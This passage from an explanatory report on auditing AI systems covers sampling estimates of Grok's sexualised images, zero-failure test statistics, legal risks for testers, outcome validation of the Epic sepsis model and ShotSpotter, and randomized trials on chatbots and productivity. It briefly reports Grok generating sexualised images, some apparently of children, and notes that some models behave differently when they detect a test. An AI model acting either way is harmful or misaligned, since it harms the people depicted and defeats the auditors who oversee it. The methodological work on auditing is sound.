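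The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports, including 101 that appeared to show children. Applying those shares to the total gives:

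**12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images**

**101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children**

Sampling error is small for the first estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The interval for the second is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH did not choose the prompts, so these figures reflect what users requested as well as how Grok responded. They estimate prevalence among Grok's images on X during a surge, and don't cover a normal week or images people made privately in Grok's app.

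The figures also depend on CCDH's definition of a sexualised image, which included photorealistic people in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not examine users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images Grok generated from scratch, and the three million is not a count of non-consensual images. CCDH also used an AI tool to classify the sample, and the confidence intervals above don't account for its errors.

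Two other groups examined Grok's images at around the same time. Conger and colleagues used AI models to find sexualised images of women and checked a selection by hand. The research group AI Forensics collected images without filtering for content and counted people in minimal attire (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

| Group | Images | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
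| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. Women in minimal attire therefore appeared in about 43% of all images, close to the Times's 41%. The definitions and dates differ, so this is only rough confirmation, but all three estimates are too high for sampling error to explain.

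X and xAI did not respond to the Times. The news agency AFP emailed xAI and received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). X said publicly that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and announced restrictions on the feature.

Outsiders could sample Grok's images because they were public, unlike most chatbot conversations.

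### When a test finds no failures

A system can pass every test and still fail often in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%**

Finding no failures in 300 tests is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. Over 10 million such interactions, that would mean up to 100,000 failures, though there could also be none. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so an auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 1,000 failures.

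The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent and resemble the 10 million real interactions. Three hundred rewordings of ten prompts provide much less evidence, because the system may handle every version of a prompt the same way.

The same arithmetic applies to the missing parental alerts. If the institute had used 13 accounts and all had been linked for long enough, the absence of alerts would be compatible with an alert rate of up to about 21%. If only six had been linked for long enough, the limit would be about 39%. In either case the system would miss most conversations like the testers', so whether the accounts were properly linked matters more than how few there were.

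### Objections and how auditors can answer them

Developers often object that test prompts are unrealistic. The broadcasters asked their questions in new chats and added an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted the blocks during the test. The graders did not penalise assistants for using other outlets, but nobody knows how these conditions affected the 45% figure. Tests with simulated users have a similar problem, and Diakopoulos considers data donated by real people more realistic.

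Auditors can take prompts from donated chat histories or public conversation sets, but this works less well for rare emergencies. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI has estimated, a random sample of 4,000 users would contain about six such users. Scripted prompts can provide hundreds of these cases, and an auditor with usage data can weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs.

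Another objection is that the product has changed since the test. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT when its free version used GPT-4o by default, and OpenAI had moved it to GPT-5 by 16 October 2025. Auditors can answer this by repeating the test. In the BBC's own two rounds, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%.

Even a repeated test can't always show what caused a change. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI might have altered the underlying model between the Institute's two rounds of testing, in which case the teen settings may not explain the differences. Companies may also announce features before launching them. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but did not launch them until 10 September, so testers could not have evaluated them between those dates.

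Companies also question the motives of the people who choose the cases. Broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, although ABC News reports that it also receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. Auditors can reduce the influence of these interests by fixing the criteria before they see any outputs, as the psychiatrists did, and by hiding the product's name from graders, as the broadcasters did. Publishing the prompts lets others repeat the test, but developers may then train on them, so auditors may want to hold some back.

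Grading needs checks as well. The institute did not calculate how often its graders agreed with one another. The broadcasters' project teams reviewed every significant issue the journalists reported, but did not describe a similar review of all the answers the journalists passed. The process was therefore probably better at catching mistaken criticisms than missed errors.

Random sampling prevents auditors from choosing the cases, but they still decide what counts as a failure. Publishing separate counts for swimwear, underwear and explicit poses, for example, would let readers apply a narrower definition than CCDH's. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and outside auditors can't easily rule this out.

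### Terms of service, legal risk and safe harbours

Outside testers may have to break a company's rules to do their work. Terms of service commonly require accurate registration details, restrict automated data collection and forbid attempts to get around safeguards. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old breaks the rule on registration details, and a researcher who collects thousands of posts may break the one on data collection.

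A company can respond by closing the tester's account, which may end a study without a legal dispute. The research group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its work on non-consensual sexual images (Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*). A company can also sue. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over collecting data that showed hate speech had risen after he bought the platform. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its Grok estimate. Defending such a case can cost a small organisation a great deal even if it wins.

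Outside testers also have to consider criminal law. In the United States, researchers challenged the federal computer-crime law in court because they wanted to create fictitious profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. A judge ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate that law. The ruling helps testers in similar situations, but a company can still sue them for breach of contract.

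AI researchers have proposed a safe harbour, an arrangement that protects people who test a system in good faith. In its fullest form, the developer promises not to take legal action against testers who follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. The developer also promises not to suspend their accounts for the testing or, if an automated system suspends them, to restore access quickly. The second promise matters because a tester who has lost access can't finish an audit, even with no risk of a lawsuit.

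The main objection to protecting testers is that people trying to misuse a system could claim to be researchers. Developers can address this by registering testers in advance or by judging their conduct afterwards. Registration is easier to enforce, but it lets a developer exclude its critics unless someone else, such as a university or a public body, decides who qualifies. Judging conduct afterwards keeps testing open to anyone but leaves testers unsure whether they will be protected.

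A developer's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies. It would not protect a tester who prompted a system to produce sexual images of children, which is a crime in many countries. Legislators would have to create an exception for such tests, or auditors would have to sample existing outputs instead, with legal safeguards for handling them.

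## Comparing a system's outputs with what later happened

Some AI systems predict events that a hospital, police force or public agency later records anyway. An auditor can check such a system by outcome validation, which compares its past outputs with those records. Because the cases are real, the auditor doesn't have to show that test prompts resemble actual use. The method's weakness is that the records may be incomplete or measure the wrong thing.

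### How the comparison works

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it. The study, which University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarises, illustrates the usual steps:

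1. The auditor freezes the system's past outputs, keeping each score as it stood at the time. Rerunning the model later could let in information that staff did not have. The Michigan team took the scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.
2. The auditor defines the outcome and looks it up for every case. The team used official criteria for sepsis and found it in 2,552 stays.
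3. The auditor counts the correct alerts, false alarms and missed cases. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.
4. The auditor repeats the count for groups such as men and women.
5. The auditor asks whether staff acted on the output and whether it told them anything new.

The study's totals give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
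| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

**sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%**

**share of alerts that were right = 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%**

**false alarm rate = 6,128 / 35,903 ≈ 17%**

The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one who had sepsis. The alerts were still somewhat informative, since 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 5% of patients without one.

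For the fifth step, the team checked which patients had received antibiotics in time. Only 183 patients with sepsis had an alert and were treated late, about one for every 38 alerts. An alert could most clearly have helped these patients. But if alerts prompted some of the timely treatment, this count leaves out that benefit.

The study also reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the alert threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Michigan team measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

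Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and he didn't think Epic had miscalculated. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that definition by flagging cases a doctor has already noticed.

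The Michigan researchers were independent of Epic but not of the deployer, because their own health system ran the model and had chosen its threshold.

### The sepsis model since 2021

Michigan had already paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later examined when the model's correct predictions arrived at the same hospital. It analysed 77,582 stays three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions.

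| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop may come from the model having fewer test results at that stage, but that doesn't help a nurse who needs an early warning. Auditors of warning systems therefore have to decide which outputs came too late to count. Without that step, an audit of this model could have reported 0.87.

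In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. Andrew Wong, the first author of the 2021 study, led a larger validation of this version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. His team set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

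| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The new version of the sepsis model performed better than the old one at every site, but its performance varied so much between sites that a hospital can't rely on another hospital's result. A threshold of 35, which works at MetroHealth, would miss many more cases at Michigan. MetroHealth's false alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct because far fewer of its patients had sepsis.

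Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The mix of patients also affected the AUROC. In about 68% of the visits, people went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was 0.75 for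 patients admitted from the emergency department.

Neither study found the model clearly worse for a particular racial group. Wong and colleagues saw no major differences beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. But two groups with the same AUROC can have different rates of missed cases at the alert threshold, so an auditor should report those rates too.

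Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts saved lives, which would require a comparison group, ideally in a randomised trial. Epic told them that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter detects gunfire with microphones placed around a city. When its software flags a sound, an employee of the company that makes the system listens to the recording, and the company alerts the police if the employee thinks it was a gunshot. Police records cover only the sounds that pass this review, so an audit based on them tests the software and the reviewer together.

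*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers all 50,176 alerts to which the city sent officers between January 2020 and May 2021. The city gives each incident an event number, under which officers report an outcome. The office found evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of the alerts, or 9.1%.

Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. The share is 9.1% if none of them led to such evidence and 25.7% if all of them did. The office also kept up to 8,379 alerts that the city had tagged as duplicates. If these were mostly the alerts with no recorded outcome, the best figure is 10.9%, the share among alerts that had one.

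The MacArthur Justice Center had already studied an overlapping period and found that 86% of police responses ended without a report of any crime. Its lawyers used the analysis to support a criminal defendant's challenge to ShotSpotter evidence. An advocacy group and a city watchdog reached similar results from the same kind of data, so the motives of either one are less likely to explain the results.

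The inspector general also tried to link alerts to police stops, and matched 2.1% of alerts to a stop. In about 80% of the matched reports, officers had written only the last five digits of a ten-digit event number, so staff had to reconstruct the rest. Staff then searched officers' written accounts for mentions of ShotSpotter and found 1,366 more stops that matched no alert. In a sample of 72 of these accounts, many officers referred to how often alerts occurred in the area rather than to a particular alert. The office concluded that the system had changed how some officers treated people in those neighbourhoods, an effect that counting correct and false alerts would not have revealed.

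A real gunshot may leave no casing, victim or witness, so the 9.1% is closer to a minimum for the share of alerts that were right, not a measure of ShotSpotter's accuracy. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* quotes the office's complaint that police record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis of the effectiveness of the technology".

In 2024 the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, examined the police department's contract for the same product. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that officers confirmed a shooting after 122 of the 940 alerts in June 2023 (13%). They judged 47 alerts (5%) to be false and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they didn't confirm, or twice that if two officers answered each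 one.

The system had nevertheless usually met its contractual target of 90%, which the contract calculates like this:

**alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed)**

False alarms raise this score because the formula counts every alert as a success, confirmed or not. In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts and missed 20 shootings, which gave it 84%. If it had sent another 100 false alerts, it would have scored 202/222, or 91%, and met the target. Missed shootings lower the score only if the police learn of them some other way. The auditors picked July 2022 because it had the year's lowest contractual score, but it had the highest share of confirmed alerts (20%) of the eight months they sampled.

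The police department objected that later investigation may confirm more shootings. It doesn't track these cases, so neither side could say how many there are. It also argued that faster responses matter more than confirmed shootings. The auditors found that officers reached the scene 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after an emergency call about shots outdoors. Public data had suggested a gain of five minutes. The department said the true gain was larger than 98 seconds because people hesitate before calling. The 98 seconds also leave out the 43 seconds that ShotSpotter took on average to send an alert.

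Nobody had called the emergency line about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. These 33 are the audit's best evidence of what the system added, because the police might not otherwise have known about them. The audit gave the city the numbers to decide for itself whether detecting those shootings justifies 940 responses.

The comptroller advised against renewing the contract without a fuller evaluation, and the police department refused to wait for one. ShotSpotter's maker published a rebuttal, *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024).

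Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024. In a November 2026 referendum, voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Two weeks later, the city council gave officials 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum (2026), *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). Phoenix has just renewed a $6 million contract for gunshot detection, though Buchanan (2026) notes in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that there is still limited data to show that the technology works.

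### Three ways records can mislead

Many agencies record outcomes only for the people a system selects. Suppose 10,000 students receive a larger grant because they say they live away from their parents. Half attend vocational colleges and half attend universities. A program picks 1,000 of them for home visits, 800 from the colleges and 200 from the universities, and inspectors find that 10% of those visited in each group broke the rules.

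The program correctly flagged 100 students, but nobody visited the other 9,000. If 1% of them also broke the rules, the program caught 100 of 190 offenders, a sensitivity of 53%. If 10% did, it caught 100 of 1,000 and was no better than random selection. The agency's files would also contain 80 offenders from vocational colleges and only 20 from universities, although inspectors found offenders at the same rate in both groups. A new model trained on those files could lead to even more inspections of students at the colleges.

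Inspectors can fix this by also visiting a random sample of students the program did not select. Among 500 of them, they would expect to find about five offenders in the first case and 50 in the second. Shootings that ShotSpotter misses pose the same problem, since the police hear about them only if someone reports them.

An alert can also change the outcome it predicts, so a model can appear less accurate when staff prevent more of the cases it flags. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model raises 200 alerts, 60 of them for patients in this group, so its sensitivity is 60% and 30% of its alerts are right. Nurses respond quickly and prevent 30 of those 60 cases. The records then contain 70 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 30, so its sensitivity appears to be 43% and only 15% of its alerts appear right.

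The bias can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the diagnosis it predicted. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which is reassuring, but opposing changes could have cancelled out.

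Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by running the model silently, so that it scored every patient but no clinician saw the scores. Wong and colleagues could not do this because their hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. The best time for a silent test is therefore before clinicians start using the model.

The third problem is measuring an outcome that is a poor proxy for the one that matters. Obermeyer and colleagues drew attention to this in 2019 with a case from US health care in which cost was used as a proxy for medical need. In a made-up version, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who are seriously ill. Treating each ill patient costs $10,000 a year in the first group but $6,000 in the second, because its members find it harder to see a doctor. A program offers extra care to everyone whose predicted cost is more than $8,000.

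Suppose the system's cost predictions are perfect, and it selects all 200 ill patients in the first group and none in the second. An auditor who compared its predictions with later spending would find no errors in either group, but comparing them with illness would show a sensitivity of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. To find the fault, the auditor needs a measure of health, such as test results or the number of chronic illnesses, because more data on spending would not expose it.

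### Why the method suits some systems better than others

Outcome validation works best when a system makes one kind of decision about one person or event, and someone records the result soon afterwards. A sepsis score meets these conditions because a hospital number links it to the patient's record, and the patient usually develops sepsis or goes home within days. Hiring software is harder to validate this way because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

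This comparison works poorly for general chatbots. A single conversation may cover a rash, a tax form and a quarrel with a sister, and no record shows how each turned out. The user may ignore the advice, follow part of it or ask someone else. Even if a hospital recorded the outcome, its records and the developer's logs share no identifier that would let an auditor match them.

An auditor could still validate a narrow part of a chatbot's work. For example, researchers could find people who had described chest pain to a chatbot and ask permission to see their conversations and medical records. They could code each reply as advice to seek urgent care or to wait, then compare it with the eventual diagnosis. The calculations and problems would be the same as for the sepsis model. People who died could not give permission, those who stayed at home might never get a diagnosis, and good advice would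 prevent some of the emergencies that would have shown it was right.

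## Experiments that measure effects on people and organisations

Outcome validation can show whether a system's predictions were right, but not what would have happened to people without the system. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a chatbot over the same month, so they need other people or other tasks for comparison.

Comparing users with non-users is usually misleading. Suppose chatbot users average 48 points on a loneliness scale and non-users average 44. The gap has two parts:

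**gap between users and non-users = effect of the chatbot + gap that would exist anyway**

Suppose chatbot users average 48 on a loneliness scale and non-users average 44. If lonely people are more likely to take up chatbots, the users might have averaged 47 without them, which would mean the chatbots raised their average by one point rather than four. If the users would have averaged 50 without chatbots, the chatbots made them less lonely, even though they are still lonelier than non-users.

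Usage logs can't show what caused a change in users, even when they cover the same people for months. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. A small group's conversations became more emotional, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives had caused the change.

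### Ways to obtain a comparison

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence of a system's effects. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the system, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence of an effect. Researchers can also randomise tasks, hospital wards or schools.

When most people already use a system, researchers can pay a random selection of them to stop. This measures the effect of stopping, which may not be the opposite of the effect of starting. For example, someone who is out of practice at a task may do it worse without AI than they did before they had it.

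Deployers often introduce a system at different sites on different dates, and the sites that are still waiting can serve as the comparison. In an invented case, a hospital group installs sepsis software in two hospitals in January and plans to add two more in July. From one spring to the next, the death rate falls from 3.0% to 2.4% in the first pair and from 3.2% to 2.9% in the second:

**effect = (2.4 − 3.0) − (2.9 − 3.2) = −0.3 percentage points**

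A simple before-and-after comparison would have doubled the estimate of the software's effect. The smaller estimate assumes that both pairs would have improved equally without the software, which would be wrong if managers had started with the hospitals that were already improving fastest. Drawing the order by lot makes this unlikely.

In a natural experiment, an outside event creates the comparison. An outage might cut off a chatbot for a day, or a regulator might block it in one country but not its neighbour. Researchers don't have to arrange such events, but most are brief, and something else may change at the same time.

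### Two trials of chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people enrolled and 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Everyone was supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

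Participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, but the change could have come from the holidays or the time of year. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can only compare versions of ChatGPT with one another.

The differences between versions were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, neutral-voice users ended 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, and engaging-voice users ended 0.03 points less lonely. The adjustment is a problem because the assigned version affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and engaging-voice users averaged 6.16. Someone who spends six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group, so comparing people with equal usage can undo the balance that random assignment created.

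The trial also lost 61% of the people who enrolled. The researchers excluded participants who missed three days in a row or did not stick to their assigned mode. If one version drove away a particular kind of person, the people who finished in each group were no longer comparable.

People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how long to use it, so this is a correlation, as OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research.

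A Stanford-led team has since compared using AI with going without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

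Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.10 would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact, but their mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

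About 84% of participants had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the researchers suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Some participants described turning to other people for this kind of help, but 42% of the written answers reported little or no change in social life.

Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Someone paid to give up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem by having everyone give up AI for some time, but one day probably creates weaker expectations than fourteen.

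Dropout may also have biased the result. In the fourteen-day group 14% failed to finish, compared with 26% in the one-day group, perhaps because the bonus was $80 for fourteen days and $5.71 for one. The trial understates the effect if the one-day group mainly lost people who were becoming lonelier, and overstates it if the group mainly lost people who were becoming less lonely. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting for dropout, but reweighting can only correct for characteristics they measured.

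### How many people a trial needs

Effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations require large trials. For two equal groups, the standard formula is:

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²**

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For an effect of 0.1:

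**2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people per group**

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, three times the effect they found. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would need only about 175 per group.

Measuring the outcome before the trial as well as after it reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can then remove much of the variation between people. If the scores before and after correlate at r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, this factor is 0.36 and the trial needs about 565 people per group. Loneliness is stable enough for this to help a great deal. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, a one-point difference in loneliness at the start predicted a difference of 0.88 points at the end.

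Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness beforehand and several times afterwards, so their trial was more precise than its size suggests. It could still have exaggerated the effect. At that precision, only an estimate of about 0.09 or more would be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, the trial would produce a significant estimate about one time in five, and each time it would overstate the effect by at least three quarters. Other researchers should repeat the experiment with more people before anyone treats 0.10 as the size of the effect.

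An experiment needs even more participants if some don't follow their assignment. If a fifth of the people assigned to abstain keep using AI as before, an effect of 0.1 shrinks to an average difference of 0.08, and the required number rises from 1,570 to about 2,450.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. To find out whether a chatbot raises the risk of a crisis from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 people per group. Few outside teams can recruit that many without help from a developer or a public health service.

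### Randomising tasks to measure productivity

METR tested whether AI makes experienced programmers faster in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers did not distort the comparison.

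Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Their mistake is a reason to distrust self-reported gains such as those in Anthropic's survey of Claude users.

Becker and colleagues also criticise the outcome measures used in earlier studies. Those field and natural experiments found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they counted things like lines of code. AI can write longer code that does the same job, so these counts can rise without any gain in productivity. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI.

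METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

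An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 200 hours to 150, or by 25%. If the developer withholds 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment covers the other 60 and finds a fall from 120 hours to 110, or 8%. Even perfect random assignment can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that enter the experiment.

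METR released the data, so outsiders could analyse it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's view that the tasks developers didn't submit would have raised the estimate. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning everyone the same tasks. Assigned tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would resemble their real work less closely.

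### A trial inside a screening programme

A Swedish trial tested AI within an existing breast-screening service. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a method supported by AI. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software scored each image and marked suspicious areas, then sent high-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the new division of work, which is more useful to a hospital than the software's accuracy alone.

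In a large trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Even at that scale, clear evidence took time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women the rates were 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

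Some cancers found by screening would never have made the patient ill, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit. The researchers therefore followed the women to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse by more than a set margin, so it is stronger evidence for using AI to save radiologists' time than for claiming that AI prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

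### The 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram

The most ambitious experiments on a technology company's users were run on social media. Only the company could change what a random group of users saw, but the public had little reason to trust a study that the company controlled. The organisers tried to solve this problem, which AI auditors also face.

Facebook, now Meta, announced the project in August 2020. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. The founders of Social Science One, a body that arranges research partnerships with industry, had recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, who worked with Meta's researchers.

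The parties agreed on several safeguards in advance. Facebook (2020) said that the researchers would record their hypotheses and methods before seeing results, publish in open-access journals and obtain users' consent. The company planned to share de-identified data so that others could check the analysis. It could not restrict the findings, and the academics took no pay from it. Facebook invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the work and comment on it publicly.

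The research organisation NORC surveyed users in up to six waves. According to its *2020 Election Research Project*, it also collected participants' Facebook and Instagram logs, records of their other browsing and public voting data. The researchers could therefore compare what people saw on the platforms with what they believed and did elsewhere.

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In the experiments, the team altered the feeds of randomly chosen users, for example by showing posts chronologically or removing reshared posts. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Wagner's summary that these changes did not reduce polarisation or improve political knowledge, and that removing reshared posts reduced knowledge. Another experiment removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for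 six weeks, in samples of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The project also paid people to leave the platforms, and Zhao and colleagues adopted that design for their trial.

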